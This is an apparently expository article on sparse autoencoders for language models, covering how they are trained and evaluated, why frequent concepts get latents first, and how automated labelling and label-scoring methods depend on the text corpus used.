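# Sparse autoencoders and automated interpretation: do features found in one dataset hold for other text?

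## How a sparse autoencoder finds variables in a set of texts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts a person can understand. The language model computes long lists of numbers for each piece of text, and the SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a large catalogue. Researchers hope that each component stands for something recognisable, such as legal language or a bug in a computer program. The idea comes from dictionary learning, an older technique that models data as sparse combinations of learnt parts. Much of the current work applying SAEs to language models goes back to two 2023 papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, and *Towards Monosemanticity* by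 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

An SAE's components have no labels, so researchers usually have a second language model read the passages on which a component is active and write a short label for it. This is called automated interpretation. Training the SAE and labeling its components both rely on a particular set of texts, so the results may describe only those texts. The extent of this problem depends first on what the SAE does with the text.

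### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, which reflects the token and the text before it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Most SAEs work on the residual stream, which has 512 entries per token in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the small open models that Cunningham and colleagues studied.

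Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A neuron is a single unit of a layer and outputs one number, and researchers call neurons with such mixed responses polysemantic. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a count for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with about 307,000 neurons. The much larger GPT-4 wrote short explanations that captured over half the variance in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of them, under 2%.

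Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network that stores each feature along one of these nearly perpendicular directions can hold more features than it has dimensions. However, the features interfere, so reading one also picks up a little of all the others that are present. This interference stays small if nearly all features are absent on any given token, so the arrangement is only useful when features are sparse. Each neuron then contributes to many directions and fires on unrelated things.

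Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without it and found that the neurons still responded to a mix of topics. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on the first feature alone, the model has to guess among the other three the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. The model predicts better if the neuron fires on two of the four features, which lowers the loss to ln 2, about 0.69.

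On either account the neuron is the wrong unit, and the thing to look for is a set of directions, many more than there are dimensions, such that each activation is close to a weighted sum of just a few. This looks impossible at first, because it asks for thousands of unknown weights from a few hundred known numbers. What makes it feasible is the demand that almost all the weights be zero. (Whether the directions that come out match variables the model itself computes with is a separate dispute.)

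### Encoder, decoder and loss

To fit an SAE, researchers first run the language model over a body of training text and save the activation at one layer for every token. Cunningham and colleagues fitted one set of dictionaries to roughly 7 million activations from the first 10,000 entries of the Pile, a public text collection, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used 40 billion tokens for their largest SAE, on GPT-4. The language model does not change during fitting, and the SAE's only input is the saved activations.

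Let x be one activation with d entries, and let n be the number of units in the SAE, normally far larger than d. The encoder computes a firing strength for each unit:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one unit, and the further x points along that row, the higher the unit's raw score. The two b terms are fixed offsets that training also adjusts; $b_{\text{enc}}$ works as a threshold. ReLU replaces every negative score with zero, so a unit whose score falls short of its threshold is simply off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from whatever is left on:

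$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one unit's direction in the activation space. The output is the offset plus the sum of the active units' directions, each multiplied by that unit's firing strength. Many papers call these units "features", but calling them latents avoids confusion and leaves "feature" for the property that a latent supposedly stands for. The full set of latents with their directions is the dictionary.

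Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to make one quantity small:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a sparsity penalty, called L1, on the total firing strength, weighted by the constant λ. Halving every firing strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve this penalty without changing the rebuilt activation. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplies each strength by the length of its direction inside the penalty. The choice affects how smoothly training runs, but *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the two versions have the same optimal solutions up to scaling.

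Gao and colleagues drop the L1 penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest raw scores and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. They give two main reasons for dropping the penalty. First, the goal is to limit the number of active latents, and the penalty does this only indirectly, so researchers have to search for a λ that gives the sparsity they want. Second, the penalty pushes all firing strengths below their proper values.

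A toy case with two dimensions and three latents shows both versions at work. Give the latents the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Set the offsets to zero, let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, and let k = 1. For the activation (3, 4) the raw scores are 3 for A, 4 for B, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for C. TopK keeps C, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. Two more activations complete a training set of three tokens:

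| Activation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Latent kept | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | C | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | A | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 5) | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | B | (0, 5) | 1 |

If ReLU replaced TopK and nothing else changed, all three latents would fire on (3, 4) and the decoder would return (6, 8), so a ReLU encoder has to learn weights and thresholds that keep A and B off. The L1 penalty favors this solution. A and B at strengths 3 and 4 also rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but their strengths add up to 7, compared with 5 for C alone. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for A and B and 0.5 for C. The loss is lowest when C's strength is 4.95 rather than 5, because the small reduction in strength lowers the penalty by more than it raises the squared error. Gao and colleagues criticize this effect, which is called shrinkage.

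The third token still has an error of 1. Further training would remove it by turning B slightly, to about (0.20, 0.98), so that it points straight at (1, 5). The dictionary would then reconstruct all three tokens perfectly, but it would be useless because each token would have its own latent. Dorrell derives the same result for the L1 version, where giving every data point its own latent is an optimal solution if there are enough latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide TopK SAE with k = 1 could also reconstruct everything and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". An SAE finds general patterns only because it has far fewer latents than there are distinct activations, so each latent has to serve for many tokens.

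### Measures of quality

One of the numbers researchers report for every SAE is L0, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as the average number of latents active on an input. In the toy case, L0 is 1. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

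Explained variance measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, compared with guessing the mean activation for every token. The mean of the three toy activations is (2, 3), and guessing it each time gives squared errors of 2, 9 and 5, which total 16. The SAE's total squared error is 1, so it leaves 1/16 of the variance unexplained and explains the other 94%. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65%, so their dictionaries may have failed to capture up to 35% of the variance in that model's activations.

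A small error in the activation can still matter a lot to the language model, or a large one hardly at all. For this reason a third measure, loss recovered, looks at the model's predictions. Researchers splice the rebuilt activation into the running model in place of the real one and record how well it now predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

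Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. If $H_{\text{orig}} = 3$, $H_{\text{SAE}} = 3.5$ and $H_{\text{zero}} = 12$, the score is $(12 - 3.5)/(12 - 3)$, or about 94%. The measure is still used, for instance in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which calls it the cross-entropy loss score.

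The share of loss recovered makes an SAE look better than it is, because replacing the residual stream with zeros damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with their own largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. They also report a measure that seems less misleading: with the SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss matches that of a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

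Some latents stop firing during training. A latent usually counts as dead if it has not fired over 10 million tokens. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents working. Bricken and colleagues revive dead latents during training by pointing them at activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

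A dictionary can score well on all of these measures and still be uninformative. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, treats the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. The scores also depend on the text used to compute them. Explained variance and L0 are averages over tokens, and a latent that is dead on ten million tokens of news may fire constantly on chemistry papers. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) notes that earlier work had evaluated SAEs on samples of their own training data, which gives little information about how they perform on other text.

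### Why frequent concepts come first

To train a probe, a simple classifier on activations, a researcher first chooses what to detect and collects examples of it. Training an SAE requires no such choice, and *Position* (2025) recommends the method for this reason, as a way to discover things that nobody had thought to look for. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and the loss, averaged over every token of the training text, determines which patterns get one.

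Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one spare latent. Using it lowers the average loss by the share of tokens on which it fires, multiplied by the error it removes on each of those tokens (less any sparsity penalty it adds). A latent for a concept that is absent from the text removes no error, however important the concept may be to the language model elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, the spare latent could represent a rare concept that the dictionary does not yet cover, removing an error of 100 units per token. Alternatively, it could help split a common concept, which already has a latent, into two finer ones, removing a further 0.05 units per token.

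| Use of the spare latent | Share of tokens | Error removed per token | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare concept | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Splitting a common concept | 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| The same rare concept in a text that is richer in it | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

In the first text, the split has five times the benefit of the rare concept, although the rare concept matters two thousand times more wherever it occurs. In the richer text, the rare concept has two hundred times the benefit of the split. The two benefits are equal when the rare concept occurs in one token in 200,000. The same language model represents the concept in the same way in both cases, and the dictionary's contents differ only because the mix of text does. Researchers have since retrained SAEs on other text to make use of this.

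Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give the argument a formal shape. Write $p_i$ for the frequency of feature i, $n_i$ for the number of latents devoted to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ for the loss that remains on it with that many latents. Training an SAE with N latents then comes down to choosing the $n_i$, which must add up to N, so as to minimise

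$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

If each feature is either present or absent and a single latent can capture it completely, the optimal dictionary of N latents has one for each of the N most frequent features and none for rarer ones. Larger dictionaries add latents for the remaining features in order of frequency.

An SAE may split a feature that comes in a continuous range, such as position on a circle, among many latents. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs trained on points from a circle kept lowering their loss slightly by covering it with dozens of ever narrower latents. If a common feature takes up latents in this way, rarer features may never get any. In one of their simulations, where only the most common feature behaved like this, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. Their model makes simplifying assumptions that they admit are false of real networks,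 for example that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. They also leave open whether real SAEs behave this badly. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well, which may be closer to what happens in language models, adding latents soon stopped lowering the loss.

In real SAEs, extra latents seem both to split existing features into more specific ones and to represent features that smaller SAEs miss. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, a latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each more specific. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes that had no nearby match in the smallest.

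The objective also favours some features over others for reasons besides frequency. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only while some other latent is firing. Every labrador is a dog, so a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs cannot stably coexist with a "labrador" latent. Either the "dog" latent splits into latents for breeds, or it stops firing on labradors, which researchers call absorption. Dorrell found that a real SAE satisfied such conditions on its training text and violated them increasingly often on text less similar to it. The averaging in the objective can also be changed. Muhamed and colleagues used a loss that gives extra weight to poorly reconstructed activations, together with text from the field of interest, to bring out rarer concepts.

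### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known measurement of the frequency effect, from May 2024, used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has long since replaced. Templeton and colleagues tested chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 examples of each, all with single-word names. To find out whether the dictionary had a latent for an example, they gave the model a short phrase that named it, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had the model write a label for each latent. A human rater then decided whether any label singled out the example. They compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data.

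Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, and those that appear rarely or not at all did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer names, and the cut-off was similar for all four kinds of concept. In each of the three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest SAE, which had about 12 million working latents, that is slightly less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working latents, more than eighty times as many.

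Under Zipf's law, a regularity found in many kinds of text, the hundredth most common item is about a hundred times rarer than the most common one, and the thousandth about a thousand times rarer. If the N most frequent concepts get the N latents, the frequency cut-off should therefore fall in proportion to 1/N, which fits the results from the three SAEs rather well. The paper presents the link to Zipf's law only as speculation, and its counts were rough because they came from searching for the bare name, so every mention of "lead" in any sense counted towards the metal.

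A language model can have a concept for which the autoencoder has no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs on request, and could name dozens of streets in many areas, yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The rebuilt activation may still contain the missing information, since several broad latents can together identify something narrow. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City. In such a case, there is no single variable for the concept that a person could find, label and count.

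The study also leaves it unclear whether a name's frequency matters in the SAE's training text or in the model's. The SAE's training text was very similar to the mix on which Anthropic had pretrained the model, so a name that was rare in one was rare in the other. The SAE may have had too few examples of a rare borough to give it a latent. Or the model may represent the borough only weakly because its training text contained little about it, in which case changing the SAE's training text would help less than the arithmetic suggests.

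## How a language model labels the variables and scores the labels

A dictionary with millions of latents is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model. The method was first used on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and write a short explanation of the pattern. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation was scored on how accurate those predictions were. OpenAI published explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, and called the explanations imperfect. According to the paper's credits, Leo Gao, who later led the work on TopK SAEs, was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

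In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version of the method for SAE latents. EleutherAI, the research group behind this version, had described an earlier one in a July 2024 blog post.

### From firing passages to a label

The pipeline starts by running the language model and the SAE over a labelling text and recording where each latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, in stretches of 256 tokens. A latent that never fires on this text cannot get a label. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents in an average layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, which is closer to the text that Google used to train the SAE, only 1% never fired. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length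 used in the SAE's training, the share that never fired on RedPajama fell from 15% to 5%. A smaller SAE for the same model, with 16,000 latents, had far fewer latents that rarely fired, so the researchers suggested that the larger one had learnt more dataset-specific features.

Next, researchers choose which passages to show the explainer, the model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 passages of 32 tokens per latent. The prompt marks the tokens on which the latent fired and gives the firing strengths after each passage. In an example from EleutherAI, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a sensible label would be something like "English idioms". Labelling a million latents this way cost about $200. A latent that depends on something said a page earlier will probably get a poor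 label, because a 32-token passage won't include it.

The 40 passages can be the ones on which the latent fired most strongly, or a sample from its whole range of firing strengths. For a stratified sample, researchers sort the firing passages by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and draw the same number from each. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest passages produced short, specific labels. These were good at excluding text on which the latent was silent but missed many of the weaker firings. Samples from the whole range produced labels that covered more of the firings but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Testing the labels only on the strongest passages, as earlier work often did, would not have revealed that some labels missed weaker firings.

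Some latents fire on text with no clear pattern. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and raises the probability that the next word will be "she" or "her". The explainer could explain it only when given a list of the words that the latent promotes. Paulo and colleagues therefore also tried labelling latents by their effects. They strengthened a latent while the model was writing, and measured how much this increased the label's plausibility to a second model that read the output. Latents with low scores on the ordinary tests tended to do slightly better on this one. Most published labels describe the input, however, and the scores below test labels of that kind.

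### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers score a label by giving it to another model, the scorer, and testing whether the scorer can use the label to identify where the latent fires. The three common tests differ in what the scorer has to predict.

In simulation, the test that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer reads a passage and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and identifies which ones make the latent fire, without having to find the token. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. EleutherAI's version takes seven firing passages from each decile and marks the correct tokens in five and random other tokens in two.

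A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall, meaning that it covers nearly all the passages on which the latent fires, but low precision, because it also covers many on which the latent doesn't fire. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

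The silent passages in a test determine whether it catches the broad label. Suppose a test has ten silent passages and ten firing ones, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and the scorer applies each label without mistakes. The silent passages can be random text without the word "stop", or they can all contain "stop" in some other phrase, such as "bus stop".

| Label | Recall | Accuracy with random silent passages | Accuracy with silent passages that contain "stop" |
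|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With random passages, the broad label scores as well as the correct one and better than the narrow one, but with the harder passages it scores no better than chance. Random passages are still the usual choice. EleutherAI calls them a weak test of precision that gets weaker as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific. Its researchers tried taking the silent passages from text where neighbouring latents (those with similar directions) fire, but left those results in an appendix because neighbours can also fire together.

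Simulation has the same bias. A scorer given the broad label can predict that the latent fires on every "stop" and still get a high correlation if few test passages use "stop" in other ways. Fuzzing is no stricter, because EleutherAI's version uses only passages on which the latent fires, and in those "stop" is always the right token to mark. Paulo and colleagues note that a label which identifies the token but omits the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, and recommend using both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's explanations, requiring the neuron to fire on all text that refers to the stated concept and on no other text. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates.

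Detection and fuzzing have partly replaced simulation, partly because they cost less. With Llama as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents would cost $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and at least $3,600 with simulation. They also found that the scores' correlation with human ratings of 81 labels was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing's lead is a little surprising, because EleutherAI had found on inspection that its scorer failed to identify the passages with wrongly marked tokens.

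### The limits of held-out passages

Careful studies score a label on passages that the explainer did not see, to catch labels that fit only the 40 passages it did see. But the held-out passages usually come from the same corpus, so the score cannot show how well the label would fit text from another one.

Write $f(x) = 1$ if the latent fires on passage x and 0 if it does not, and $g(x) = 1$ if the label applies to x. A detection test on passages from a corpus P estimates

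$$A_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\,f(x) = g(x)\,]$$

usually after adjusting the mix so that firing passages make up a large share of the test. More held-out passages make the estimate of $A_P$ more precise, but tell us nothing about $A_Q$ for a different corpus Q. If f and g disagree only on a kind of text that P lacks, $A_P$ is 100% and $A_Q$ can be very low.

Suppose the "stop" latent also fires on "break", the command that ends a loop in computer programs. In a general web corpus, perhaps 1% of its firings are on this command. The explainer's 40 passages will probably include none of them, and its label will be "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". A test with 50 firing passages then has a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of containing no programs, in which case the label gets a perfect score. If "break" accounts for 80% of the latent's firings in a collection of programs, the same label misses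 at least 80% of the firings there.

Paulo and colleagues report that label quality depended little on whether the labelling text came from the dataset used to train the SAE. They compared averages over some 500 latents, and an average can stay the same while the labels of individual latents get better or worse. Researchers have to score a particular label on the second corpus to learn whether it holds there.

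### How much the scores depend on the pipeline

A study from July 2026 measured how much a latent's score changes when researchers change one part of the pipeline and keep the latent the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored roughly 250 latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied four things:

- the corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or program code from GitHub)
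- the random draw of passages from a corpus
- the explainer (Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the label, with the meaning unchanged.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

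$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score from run to run. If no latent's score changed between runs, the ICC would be 1. The study follows the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor.

| What changed | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) | Fuzzing (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
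| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording the label made little difference to simulation and detection scores. Drawing new passages from the same corpus left almost none of the original ranking of latents intact, though it should have been harmless. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation, in a case where the corpus accounted for 50%. It is therefore risky to compare two SAEs using scores from different papers.

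Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, even though the ranking of individual latents changed from one corpus to another. The ten latents with the best simulation scores on the Pile and the ten best on C4 had fewer in common than two random sets of ten from the 250 latents, which share 0.4 of a latent on average. A researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" latents for closer study is therefore choosing more or less at random.

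Changing the corpus also changes the passages, and drawing new passages from the same corpus disturbs the scores about as much. The low figures for corpus changes therefore do not show that labels describe only one corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the instability between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, to sampling noise, though they allow that a latent may really behave differently on Wikipedia or GitHub. The noise may be greater here than in other pipelines because each corpus sample had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. The study also used only one scorer and one layer of each model.

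More uniform labels would not solve the problem, because the labels in the variance study stayed very similar across conditions even when their scores changed a lot. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free prose with a small structured language for labels. Its labels were more consistent than ordinary ones and just as accurate.

Latents can also be scored without labels. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used intruder detection, in which an evaluator sees four passages on which a latent fires and one on which it does not, and picks the odd one out. The four firing passages come from the same activation decile, and the intruder is a passage on which some other latent fires. They did the task themselves for 56 latents of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.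 On the most strongly firing passages, they were right 78% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

The test removes errors caused by the explainer's wording, and a latent can score well even if people recognise its pattern but cannot easily describe it. The result still depends on the corpus that supplies all five passages. A latent that fires on idioms in web text and on something unrelated in legal contracts would pass easily if the corpus had no contracts. A high score also does not prove that the language model has learnt the pattern, since latents from untrained models can score well on tests of this kind.

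### Tests on newly written text

Several recent methods test a label on newly written passages instead of searching the corpus for more. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ten passages on which a latent fired most strongly, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents and their labels. GPT-5 proposes four explanations and writes sentences to test each one. The system runs those sentences through the language model and the SAE, and GPT-5 uses the measured firing strengths to accept, revise or reject the explanations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar loop that also improved on one-shot labels.

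One of SAGE's cases closely resembles the "stop" example. Neuronpedia labeled a latent in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't", but in tests it fired on "can't" and not at all on sentences with "won't" and "don't". Another latent, in Gemma-2-2B, had a label about the locks that programs use to coordinate parallel tasks. The tests confirmed this for several programming languages. They also showed that the latent did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door", a limit that the old label had left out.

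Han and colleagues compared the two sets of labels in two ways. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out corpus passages. For generative accuracy, a model writes sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counts as a success if it makes the latent fire at more than half the highest strength in the original ten passages. The results for layer 23, the deepest that they tested, were:

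| Language model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

On Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia's labels predicted activations on held-out passages nearly as well as SAGE's did, but only 9% of the sentences written from Neuronpedia's labels made the latent fire strongly. Labels that are too broad would produce this pattern. For example, a label about "n't" picks out the right token in the corpus passages where the "can't" latent fires, and the mistake shows only when someone writes "won't". The comparison warrants caution because the study covered only ten latents per layer, and SAGE had refined its labels with much the same kind of test used to measure generative accuracy.

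Generative accuracy can't detect a label that is too narrow, which is the opposite of simulation's weakness. A writer given the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would produce only sentences that fire the latent, so the label would score 100% even though it misses "won't stop". SAGE's first explanations also come from ten corpus passages. If nothing in those passages suggests that the latent fires on program code too, GPT-5 is unlikely to test it on code.

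In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of feedback to train an explainer. They add the latent's direction to the explainer's internal activations as it reads a fixed prompt, without showing it any passages. They first trained it to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. They then had it write several candidate labels per latent, had another model write texts from each candidate, and recorded the latent's strongest firing on those texts as that candidate's score. In two further rounds, they trained the explainer to write labels like the high-scoring ones more often and labels like the low-scoring ones less often.

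He and colleagues give two examples of misleading labels. Neuronpedia described a latent in Gemma-2-9B as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but the latent did not fire on a passage about an HTML page written to fit that label. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and its core library, and the latent fired at a strength of 135.5 on a passage written from it. GPT-5 labeled a latent in Llama-3.1-8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". This latent did not fire on an ordinary sentence with such verbs, but it fired at 12.4 on a list of invented film titles containing the word "Hates". The GPT-5 label fits "hates", but it also covers thousands of words on which the latent probably does not fire.

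In both cases the new passage activated the latent more strongly than anything in Neuronpedia's records, where the highest strengths were 80.6 and 3.0. So an explainer sees only the top passages from one corpus, and a latent may respond far more strongly to text outside it. He and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, and one passage per label is weak evidence about either latent.

Across six layers of three language models, average generative accuracy ranged from 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels and from 27% to 58% for SAEExplainer's. The default labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Neuronpedia's labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19% to 56%, and in four of the six layers they closed at least three quarters of the gap between the default labels and SAEExplainer's. Using a stronger model to write the labels therefore brought much of the improvement without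 any feedback from new text.

### Labels from a latent's direction

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label a latent from its decoder direction, without using passages, so the labels might seem not to depend on the corpus. They argue that ordinary labels describe what the passages that activate a latent have in common, while the direction shows how the model itself represents the feature. Their method adds the direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model and trains the later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can label latents it wasn't trained on, including those of another SAE on the same layer, without the language model being run over a corpus again.

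SAEVerbalizer's training examples are Neuronpedia labels, which a language model wrote from the passages that activate each latent most strongly. Meng and colleagues used a model to filter them, keeping labels that were specific and that the passages consistently supported. This filter removes careless labels, but it can't remove labels that fit the corpus perfectly and fail on other text, because it checks them only against passages from that corpus. SAEExplainer also starts from Neuronpedia labels but, unlike SAEVerbalizer, is later trained with a reward for labels that make the latent activate on new text.

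The evaluation also used Neuronpedia's labels, with a language model judging whether each new label agreed with the existing one for that latent. Labels from the best version, with 27 billion parameters and 48,000 training examples, agreed for 52% of latents in the broadest test set, compared with under 2% for the same model before training. This is good evidence that a direction carries information about what a latent responds to, but it does little to show that the new labels are better than the old ones, because a real improvement counts as an error whenever the judge sees a disagreement.

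For one latent, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's was "forever". Meng and colleagues argue that the second is at least as good, because the marked word in the passages that activate the latent most strongly is always "forever". They acknowledge that agreeing with Neuronpedia's labels does not prove a label correct, and suggest that labels from agents that run their own tests could replace Neuronpedia's as training examples.

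## Using labelled variables to describe a dataset

A label that fits one corpus but fails on others misleads anyone trying to understand the language model. It does much less harm to someone who only wants to know what the corpus contains, such as a company comparing two chatbots' answers or a political scientist studying a hundred thousand speeches. They use the language model to measure the texts, so its labels only have to be accurate for those texts.

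### A reader model and its SAE

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a toolkit for describing datasets this way. They run each document through a "reader" model and record how strongly each latent of its SAE activates. The documents can be written by people or by a model other than the reader. Their main reader is Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on a million chatbot conversations. The SAE has 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 came with labels.

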